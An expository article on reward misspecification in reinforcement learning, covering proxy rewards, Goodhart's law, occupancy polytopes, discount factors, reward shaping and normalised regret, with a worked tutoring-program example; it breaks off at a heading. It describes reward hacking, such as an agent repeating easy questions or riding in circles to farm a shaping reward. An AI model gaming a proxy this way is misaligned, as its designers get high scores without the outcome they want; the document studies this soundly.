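# Proxy objectives and lost true return: what optimising a misspecified reward costs

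## Rewards, policies and stand-in objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, the reward. A designer writes the reward by hand or trains a second model to produce it. In both cases, the reward usually stands in for something the designer cares about but cannot state exactly. An agent that becomes very good at raising the reward may therefore do poorly, sometimes disastrously, at what the designer wants. Researchers have studied the size of this loss and what it depends on in a fairly young mathematical literature and an older one in economics and management.

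### States, actions and return

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to every action in every state, so running a policy from a starting state produces one reward per step.

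Comparing policies means boiling each stream down to a single number. The usual method shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward now counts in full, a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, a reward two steps later $\gamma^2$ times as much, and the sum is the return. Chance enters through the world and often through the policy too, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs, and what matters is the average over runs. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define this expected return as, in effect,

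$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots \,\big|\, \pi\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over runs of $\pi$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that earns nothing for ten steps and 1 at every step after that has a return of about 3.5. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher $J_R$.

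Papers differ in how they scale this sum. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies it by $1-\gamma$, which gives a weighted average of the rewards and turns the 10 above into a 1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a loss of 0.5 in one paper may not be the same size as a loss of 0.5 in another.

The subscript in $J_R$ is important in what follows because it shows which reward function is used to score a policy. States, actions and transition probabilities describe the world, and we can keep them fixed while changing the reward function. The same policy can then get a different score.

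### The true reward and the proxy

The true reward, $R$, scores outcomes as the designer values them, and $J_R(\pi)$ is the true return of a policy $\pi$. The proxy reward, $\tilde{R}$, is the function the agent optimises. Training depends only on $\tilde{R}$, so if two policies have the same proxy return, training does not favour the one with the higher true return.

We can speak of a "true reward" without assuming that every person has a precise table of values. The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Neither operation changes which policy is better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. A proxy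 can therefore be harmless even if its values are far from the true reward's, while one that is close almost everywhere can still get the one comparison that matters wrong.

By this standard, nearly every proxy for a complicated task is misspecified, as Laidlaw and colleagues say. Finding that a reward is imperfect is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to know how much true return is lost by optimising it.

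Designers still have decent reasons for using proxies. Some values are hard to write down. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else, and weight them against each other. Other values are easy to name but hard to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes engineers who want a recommender system to improve its users' well-being but use clicks or watch-time because a server can count those.

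The third reason is that many designers now fit the reward to data instead of writing it themselves. For large language models, the feedback may come from human judgements of answers, judgements by another model, or programs that check whether an answer is right. This feedback is limited. Karwowski and colleagues note that the right data can be hard to collect and interpret, and that training a policy against the learned reward moves its behaviour away from the data on which the reward was accurate.

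Neth adds that proxies are useful because they let people make decisions when the real values are too complicated to measure. A bad proxy has to be compared with what the designer would have done without one.

### Four ways a proxy can be wrong

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of several features of the world, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Real values are surely more complicated, but this sum is enough to distinguish four kinds of error.

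A proxy can omit something valued, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about food. A proxy can also leave out particular places or times. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that wants less congestion but can afford to monitor speeds only on its highways. Traffic on local streets then has no effect on the score, and congestion can move there.

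A proxy can include all the right features but weight them wrongly. If the true reward combines short commutes with gentle acceleration (to save fuel and so cut carbon emissions), a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight undercounts the emissions. In Neth's simplest version, a designer who doesn't know the weights just adds the features up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a less obvious case, in which the proxy rewards something that is valuable only as a step towards the goal and so should have zero weight. In the paper's main example, even a small positive weight makes the best policy under the proxy stay at the intermediate step forever.

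In the third kind of error, the proxy measures a different quantity that correlates with the valued one. For example, average vehicle speed can stand in for commute time. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Their definition expresses this condition in terms of a base policy, which is the behaviour that exists before optimisation. The proxy and true reward must be positively correlated over the states and actions that this policy visits, but they may differ by any amount in states it seldom or never reaches.

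Finally, a proxy can be an estimate with errors in it. A reward model fitted to a finite set of preferences will be too high for some outputs and too low for others. Part of this is noise, which more data would reduce. Part of it is systematic, and more data of the same sort may not help. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the systematic part by writing the learned reward as

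$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is the probability that an output is acceptable, $s$ is some spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the reward is genuine. Answer length is a natural candidate for $s$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how it could get in: informative answers are good and also tend to be long, so the reward model learns to score length, and selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that are no better.

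These categories overlap. For example, an estimate that relies on length is also a correlated measure. Pan and colleagues use three categories: misweighting, wrong ontology (different quantities for the same concept) and wrong scope. They classify a simulated pandemic policy whose proxy ignores political cost as wrong ontology, while the scheme above treats it as an omission. The exact classification matters little, but the categories are useful because they require different repairs: adding a missing term, adjusting a weight, measuring something else, or gathering better data.

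### Three policies for a tutoring program

Suppose a school wants a tutoring program to teach its pupils new skills. Skills are slow to assess, so the school rewards the program for each question a pupil answers correctly. The program has only three policies. It can lecture and set the occasional question, set practice just beyond what the pupil can already do, or repeat easy questions that the pupil mastered long ago. Each policy's weekly reward stays constant, the course has no fixed end and the discount factor is 0.9, so each return is ten times the weekly reward.

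| Policy | Correct answers per week | New skills per week | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Practise | 12 | 5 | 120 | 50 |
| Repeat | 30 | 1 | 300 | 10 |

A program that maximises the proxy repeats easy questions, and of the three policies that one teaches least. The school ends up with a true return of 10 when 50 was available, a shortfall of 40 that researchers call regret. (The 300 and the 10 are in different units, answers and skills, so the gap between those two numbers means nothing.)

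The proxy ranks lecturing and practising correctly. A school that had seen only those two styles of teaching would find that correct answers and learning rise together, and it would have good evidence for its choice of reward. The proxy fails on a third policy that nobody had tried, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find that policy.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

This problem is commonly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. In the version quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a pattern that economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it." Goodhart meant pressure from a government trying to control the economy. The usual explanation, which the mathematician Michael McIntyre (2000) repeats, is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If a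 central bank bases policy on one measure of money, business can move into assets that the measure does not count.

The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin, who reformulated the remark in 1996, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. Strathern's article, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), is about the auditing of British universities rather than money supply. Karwowski and colleagues observe that exam results normally track knowledge, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without increasing the student's knowledge.

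Goodhart's law is vague, though hard to dispute as a saying. It doesn't specify how large the damage is or when it begins. Read literally, it is also too strong, because plenty of measures remain useful after some use as targets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether the law holds depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts.

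In the same year as Goodhart, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a similar complaint about organisations, which he later revised. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, collects cases in which people do what is rewarded and neglect what their employers say they want. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company wanted accurate payment of surgical claims and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Its staff settled on the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so the measure missed most overpayments.

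One of Kerr's cases is from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists who assessed the legal competence of elderly and disabled people earned 325 dollars for a finding of incapacity and 125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 incapacity proceedings completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. This is limited evidence that the fees influenced the findings, because families may start such proceedings mainly when the answer is already plain, and Kerr doesn't give the rate of incapacity verdicts under a flat fee for comparison.

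Kerr's explanations for the folly include managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and the fact that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. Both are reasons for using proxies at all. He also allows for hypocrisy, where the rewarder is getting exactly what he wants and only claims to want something else. Boettger and Greer (1994) object in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward system can be a sensible way to do so. An observer therefore cannot take a mission statement as the true objective and treat every departure from it as an error in the reward.

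Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model the same worry in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They consider an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, where teachers who spend more hours drilling for the test have fewer for everything it leaves out. When a measure covers only part of the job, it is sometimes better to tie less pay to it. The model can therefore account for employers who pay a fixed wage even though they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives.

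Related work deals with incomplete contracts, which fail to specify what should happen in every circumstance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the causes that economists and lawyers have identified, including mistakes, terms that no court could enforce, and the effort of thinking through and drafting every clause. They see close counterparts in AI, namely designer error, sources of value that are hard to measure, and the cost of engineering. The parallel is good but incomplete, because a reward function has nothing to fill its gaps unless somebody builds it. Law and custom often supply the missing terms in contracts between people, so a builder knows not to knock down the neighbour's fence even if the contract doesn't mention it.

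A second difference is that the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no aim apart from its proxy, which leaves out some of what a person values. Kerr's soldiers want to get home alive and his insurance clerks want their annual raise, so the reward system has to work against those interests or around them. The AI problem is cleaner to study because laziness and self-interest play no part in it. Whatever true value the person loses comes from the gap between the proxy and what the person values, and from how hard the agent optimises the proxy.

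## How the choice of objective narrows the policies an optimiser can reach

The agent can take the same actions whichever reward is chosen. The tutoring program can still lecture or set practice after the school decides to reward correct answers. But an optimiser returns only a policy that scores highest on the reward, and for most rewards that is a single policy out of a very large number, so it never returns the others.

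### Policies as points in a polytope

The occupancy measure of a policy lists the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. Karwowski and colleagues define it as

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

A policy can thus be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, that add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing the number for a pair by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. This fails only in states the policy never visits, where its behaviour does not affect the return.

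The return is the sum over all pairs $(s,a)$ of the discounted number of visits to the pair times $R(s,a)$, so it is the dot product of these visit counts and the rewards.

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$$

The world and the policy enter only through $\eta^\pi$, and the objective enters only through $R$.

The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon without dents. Its corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and every other policy is a weighted average of corners. Finding the best policy for a reward is therefore a linear programming problem. If a flat sheet slides through the polytope in the direction in which the reward increases, the best policies are at the last place it touches. This is a single corner, unless the sheet is parallel to an edge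 or face there, in which case it is the whole edge or face.

In the tutoring program, every week looks the same, so there is one state with three actions, which are lecturing, practising and repeating. At a discount factor of 0.9, the occupancy measure is three non-negative numbers that add up to 10, and the possible measures form a triangle. Its corners are always lecturing (10, 0, 0), always practising (0, 10, 0) and always repeating (0, 0, 10). The proxy reward is correct answers per week, which is 8, 12 and 30 for the three actions, and the true reward is new skills per week, which is 2, 5 and 1. A program that tosses a coin each week between lecturing and practising is at (5, 5, 0), with a proxy return of 100 and a true return of 35. An optimiser trained on the proxy always repeats, whereas one trained on the true reward would always practise.

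Now suppose the school notices the problem and caps payment at 12 correct answers a week. Practising and repeating then tie, and every point on the edge between them is optimal under the proxy. The true return falls from 50 to 10 along that edge, and the return the school gets depends on how the optimiser breaks ties.

Points inside the triangle are even harder to reach. A linear function that has its maximum at an interior point must be constant, so a policy that mixes all three activities can be optimal only under a reward that makes every policy optimal. A school that wanted a particular mix, with some lecturing and some revision, could not get it by setting a weekly reward for each activity and optimising fully.

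### Tuning a proxy within a family

Designers seldom write one reward and leave it. They adjust a weight, look at the behaviour and adjust again. The policies within reach are then those that are optimal for at least one setting:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{F}} = \{\pi : \pi \text{ is optimal for some } \tilde{R} \text{ in } \mathcal{F}\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of proxies the designer is willing to try.

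If the family contains every possible reward, it excludes no deterministic policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that each such policy is optimal under some reward. For example, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. But a designer who could write that reward would already know the right action in every state and wouldn't need an optimiser. Practical families are much smaller, typically built from a handful of measurable features with adjustable weights.

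Suppose the school can also measure how long pupils stay logged in, which is 6 hours a week under lecturing, 4 under practising and 3 under repeating. It sets a reward of $a$ for each correct answer and $b$ for each hour, and tries different positive values of $a$ and $b$. The weekly reward is $8a+6b$ for lecturing, $12a+4b$ for practising and $30a+3b$ for repeating. Practising beats lecturing only if $b < 2a$ and beats repeating only if $b > 18a$, so no pair of positive rates makes it beat both.

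As the school raises the rate for hours, the optimal policy jumps from repeating to lecturing at about $b = 7.3a$. The true return rises from 10 to 20, and further tuning achieves nothing. No rates in this family make practising optimal, and practising has a true return of 50, so the regret is at least 30. Charging for both answers and hours could make practising optimal. To do better without such charges, the school has to add a feature that separates practising from the alternatives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the case where the proxy omits such a feature.

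### The discount factor as a restriction

The discount factor is part of the objective, but engineers often choose it for convenience. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Atari games, where researchers usually train agents with a discount factor below 1 but judge them on their undiscounted score.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 2. With a planning discount factor of 0.6, waiting is worth $2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$, so the agent takes the 1. If the designer evaluates the outcome with a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth $2 \times 0.95^2 = 1.805$. By that measure, the agent loses 0.805, or 45 per cent of the available return, even though every reward it saw was correct.

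The agent switches to waiting once the planning factor exceeds $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. Every factor above that point gives the same policy, so planning at 0.75 would have lost no return. This is an instance of a general result from 1962, which Khetarpal and colleagues call Blackwell optimality. For any finite problem, there is a threshold above which the same policy is optimal for every discount factor.

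A third option could give a reward of 1.4 after one step. The agent would prefer it to the immediate reward of 1 only if the discount factor is above 0.714, and to the reward of 2 after two steps only if the factor is below 0.7. No discount factor meets both conditions, so if the designer prefers this option for a reason the rewards leave out, changing the discount factor will never make the agent choose it.

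Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* how the set of policies that can be optimal grows with the discount factor. They fix the states, actions and reward, let the transition probabilities vary, and include every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of those probabilities. At a discount factor of 0, the set contains only the policy that takes the action with the largest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). The set gains policies as the factor rises and never loses any. If the best immediate reward is smaller in some state than in another, then for some factor below 1 the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states.

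Raising the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.95 removes no policy from the set of those that are optimal in some world. Suppose a policy is optimal in a world at 0.6, and that world is then slowed so that at each step it stays where it is with a probability of about 0.92 and otherwise moves as before. The slower transitions offset the greater patience of an agent that plans at 0.95. That agent assigns every policy exactly eight times its original value, so the same policy remains optimal.

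To show that the set becomes large, Jiang and colleagues construct a world for almost any policy. In that world, the policy's actions lead to the state with the highest reward forever, and any other action leads to a state with a lower reward forever. With a discount factor close enough to 1, that permanent difference outweighs any reward the agent could have received on the first step.

They describe $|A|^{|S|-2}$ as "almost all" of the policies, but with ten states and two actions it is only 256 out of 1,024. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the set grows steadily or jumps suddenly as the discount factor nears 1. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the growth by drawing random worlds of this size for a fixed reward until 5,000 in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually,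 roughly as $11e^{\gamma} - 10$, from 1 policy at a discount factor of 0 to about 20 at 0.99. Twenty is far below 256, presumably because random worlds rarely contain the permanent traps that the proof relies on. In ordinary problems, the discount factor may well restrict the choice of policy more than the theorem suggests.

A low discount factor narrows the set of policies that can be optimal only if something else has already fixed the reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) states a theorem in which the world is fixed, the reward varies, and the set again grows from a single policy at a discount factor of 0. This can't be right as the paper defines the set. The definition admits every reward with a single best action in each state, including the reward that gives 1 for a chosen policy's actions and 0 for all others. That reward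 makes the chosen policy optimal at any discount factor, including 0. Jiang and colleagues make the same point in passing when they explain why they hold the reward fixed.

### Search that stops short of the optimum

Real training seldom reaches the proxy's optimum, and designers often limit it on purpose. Karwowski and colleagues model this weaker optimisation in two ways. One adds to the reward a bonus for acting randomly, scaled by $\alpha$. The other has the agent choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the best proxy return available after that action. In both, a large $\alpha$ gives nearly random behaviour, and the policy approaches the proxy's optimum as $\alpha$ shrinks. For a given proxy, the reachable policies lie along a curve through the polytope, and changing $\alpha$ only moves the agent along that curve.

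In the tutoring example, both methods give each activity a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the number of correct answers per week. The curve starts in the middle of the triangle, where each activity has a probability of one third. At $\alpha = 10$, the program repeats 78 per cent of the time, practises 13 per cent and lectures 9 per cent. The probability of practising never rises above a third, because its 12 correct answers are below the average even when the three activities are equally likely.

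The curve depends on the base policy, so the same proxy can lead to the best policy or the worst. Suppose the regularisation multiplies the base policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and rescales them to add up to 1, which is the effect of penalising departures from the base policy in a one-state problem like this. If the base policy lectures half the time, practises half the time and never repeats, then the probability of repeating stays at zero however strong the optimisation pressure. The curve runs along one edge of the triangle and ends at practising, the true optimum. If the base policy repeats 1 per cent of the time, the program practises 56 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 10$, but with enough pressure it still ends up in the repeat corner.

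Karwowski and colleagues also study steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Its path consists of straight segments, all of which, except perhaps the first, lie on the boundary of the polytope. True return can rise before it falls partly because the path turns.

### Changes to the reward that cost nothing

Some changes to a reward leave the optimal policy exactly where it was. The best known is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ adds

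$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

In the discounted return, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other addition is guaranteed to do so unless the designer knows more about the environment.

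People add shaping rewards because a reward that arrives only at the goal is hard to learn from, but shaping rewards are easy to get wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded progress towards the goal and did not penalise moving away, so the agent rode in circles and collected the progress reward on every lap. If the shaping reward is based on a potential function, riding away from the goal loses the reward earned by riding towards it.

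The polytope's dimension explains why potentials have a special role in the theorem. A reward has $|S||A|$ entries, but Karwowski and colleagues show that, if the agent can reach every state, the polytope lies in a flat space of only $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. The difference is $|S|$, which is also the number of free values in a potential, one per state. Shaping moves the reward in directions in which the polytope has no width. In the tutoring problem, which has a single state, a potential of −100 adds 10 to every activity's weekly reward, and the program still repeats easy questions.

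Other changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy but not the whole ranking of policies. For example, the school could lower the reward for lecturing, and the proxy's optimal policy would stay the same because that policy involves no lecturing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

These guarantees concern the optimum, so they are weaker for an agent that stops training early. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect on every update as starting from different initial value estimates. An agent that starts from different estimates may well have a different policy when training stops. Shaping also has to use the agent's own discount factor, so it can't correct a factor that is too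 low, and the agent that plans with a factor of 0.6 would still take the reward of 1.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

So far the true reward has been Markov, meaning that it is a function of the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for certain sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their examples is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

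In a smaller example, an agent has two states and two actions, and should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this and two don't. If both good policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the bad policies are optimal too. Requiring only that the good policies score higher than the bad ones doesn't help if every policy visits both states. The polytope is then a four-sided figure with the good policies at opposite corners. The score at the point where its diagonals cross must be both an average of the good policies' scores and an average of the bad policies' scores, which is impossible if both good policies score higher than both bad ones.

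Such cases also turn up in random samples. For each of many small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But a task may be expressible in each of two worlds and still have no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will run.

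Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the optimal one, because training in complex environments usually ends at a suboptimal policy. Few tasks with several objectives have such a reward. If a single Markov reward reproduces the desired ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards, $w_1R_1 + \dots + w_kR_k$. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out putting safety strictly before speed, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum level of another. It also rules out maximising the lowest total. Under that objective, an agent that picks up one unit of either of two goods at each step should choose the good it has less of, which depends on what it has already collected.

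Most forms of risk aversion also fail the test. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second has the higher expected return, 5.5.

Adding the history to the state, so that it includes what the agent has collected so far, lets a Markov reward express some of these tasks. But the number of states grows very quickly with the length of the history, which is one reason Abel and colleagues give for sticking to Markov rewards. If a designer can't handle that many states, the reward for such a task is a proxy from the start, because no Markov reward over the original states matches what the designer wants.

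### When a narrower choice raises true return

The designer's own objective, with every policy within reach, is ideal for an agent that knows its world and can plan without limit. For other agents, restricting the policies they can reach can protect against their mistakes.

Arumugam and colleagues give a simple inequality for this. Let $J$ be the true return and $\hat{J}$ the return as the agent calculates it, perhaps from a faulty model. Let $\Pi'$ be the restricted set of policies, $\rho$ the policy in it with the highest $J$, and $\hat{\rho}$ the policy in it with the highest $\hat{J}$, which is the one the agent picks. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy of all, then

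$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\rho}) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\rho)\big] + 2\max_{\pi \in \Pi'} \big|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\big|.$$

The bracket is the return lost by excluding good policies, so it can only shrink as the set grows. The last term is the largest error the agent can make about any policy in the set. It cannot decrease as the set grows, because a larger set may include a policy that the agent badly overrates. Arumugam and colleagues were concerned with errors in the model of the world, but the proof relies only on the agent maximising $\hat{J}$ over $\Pi'$, so it also covers errors in the reward.

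Jiang and colleagues obtain their version by restricting the set through the discount factor. Their agent knows the reward but estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each action in each state. When it plans at $\gamma$ and the designer judges it at $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, its loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) + \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2N_\gamma|A||S|}{\delta}},$$

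where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $N_\gamma$ is the number of potentially optimal policies. The first term falls as $\gamma$ rises towards $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and the second rises. The numbers themselves are very loose. For the choice between 1 now and 2 later, the first term alone allows a loss of 35, when the actual loss was 0.805. The useful part is the shape, which suggests that some intermediate factor is best and that it should increase with the amount of data.

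Experiments also support planning with a lower discount factor. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, evaluated policies at a discount factor of 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience from which to estimate both transitions and rewards. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit when the agent has to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. In four grid tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, the factor that best reproduced the expert's actions was always lower. Their experiments therefore support the practical advice, even though the theorem about the size of the set does not hold.

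Restrictions other than a shorter horizon can also work. Arumugam and colleagues had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder for the agent to exploit a detailed error in the model. Their results closely mirrored those for the discount factor. The case for a restriction weakens as the agent's knowledge improves. Khetarpal and colleagues show that good prior knowledge from related tasks makes a longer horizon worthwhile.

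A limited agent may do better with a reward that differs from the designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The modified reward adds a bonus for actions that the bird hasn't taken recently in its current location, which encourages it to explore. When the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, the bonus sometimes helped as much as planning two steps further. When it could plan at least eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no bonus could improve on the designer's reward.

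The effect was much larger when the bird could plan ahead without limit but could see a worm only when standing on it.

| Bird | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| True reward | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Modified reward | 745 |
| True reward, with a memory of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The bird that pursued exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. The best modified reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on worms, and a bird using it still achieved about 65 per cent as much as the bird with a memory.

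Optimising a proxy can sometimes yield more true return than optimising the true reward, but to find such a proxy the designer must be able to measure true return. Sorg and colleagues found their bonus by simulating many candidate rewards and keeping the one under which the bird ate the most worms. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the discount factor by testing policies on held-out data, which also requires data about the true reward. A school that can't count new skills has no such test. If it restricted its tutoring program to the lessons that teachers already use, it might exclude the repetition of easy questions, or it might accidentally exclude practising, and it couldn't tell which from the number of correct answers.

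## Measuring the loss against the true optimum

The school's shortfall of 40 new skills is one example of regret. In general,

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\tilde{\pi}),$$

where the first term is the true optimum, the highest true return that any policy can earn, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is a policy with the highest proxy return. The proxy matters only through the choice of $\tilde{\pi}$. Both terms use the true reward, so they have the same units and regret can't be negative.

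Regret depends on the environment as well as on the proxy and true rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives the extreme case of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy there earns the same expected return, so optimising any proxy gives zero regret.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme case. A mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The true reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and the proxy reward is 1 for reaching the corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a hundred, a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there has an average regret of 0.01, ignoring discounting. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse has a regret of 1.

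### Putting regret on a scale

A regret of 40 new skills is easy to interpret, but most rewards have no natural unit. If each skill were worth ten points, the regret would be 400, even though the pupils had learned the same amount.

Dividing the loss by the true optimum removes this problem, since 40/50 and 400/500 are both 80 per cent. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward changes this ratio, called relative regret. Suppose the school credits every policy with ten extra skills a week. The three true returns become 120, 150 and 110, and relative regret falls to 40/150, or 27 per cent, although the differences between the policies have not changed.

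The usual solution is to divide by the gap between the best and the worst true return:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\tilde{\pi})}{\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J_R(\pi)}.$$

This measure runs from 0 for a policy that is optimal under the true reward to 1 for the worst one available. Multiplying all returns by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change it, so it is the same whether or not a paper multiplies returns by $1-\gamma$. The tutoring program scores 1, because repeating easy questions is the worst of its three policies. Lecturing would score 0.75.

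*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defends this choice of denominator, arguing that a loss is large if it covers most of the range between the best and worst possible true return, however small it looks next to the rewards themselves. The size of the rewards is a poor measure because potential-based shaping can make them arbitrarily large without changing the difference in return between any two policies. The formula is undefined only if all policies have the same true return, in which case no loss is possible.

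A more practical weakness is that the denominator depends on the worst policy, which may be one nobody would use. Suppose the tutoring program could also teach wrong methods and destroy 95 skills a week, for a true return of −950. The range becomes 1,000, and the normalised regret of repeating easy questions drops from 1 to 0.04, although the school still loses 40. When a paper reports a small normalised regret, it is worth checking what the worst policy was.

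Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a version for language models that partly avoids this. They take the best and worst returns only over policies within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the base policy, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have shifted. This excludes catastrophic policies far from the base, but also very good ones. The result is therefore regret against the best nearby policy, which can be smaller than regret against the true optimum.

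### When several policies tie

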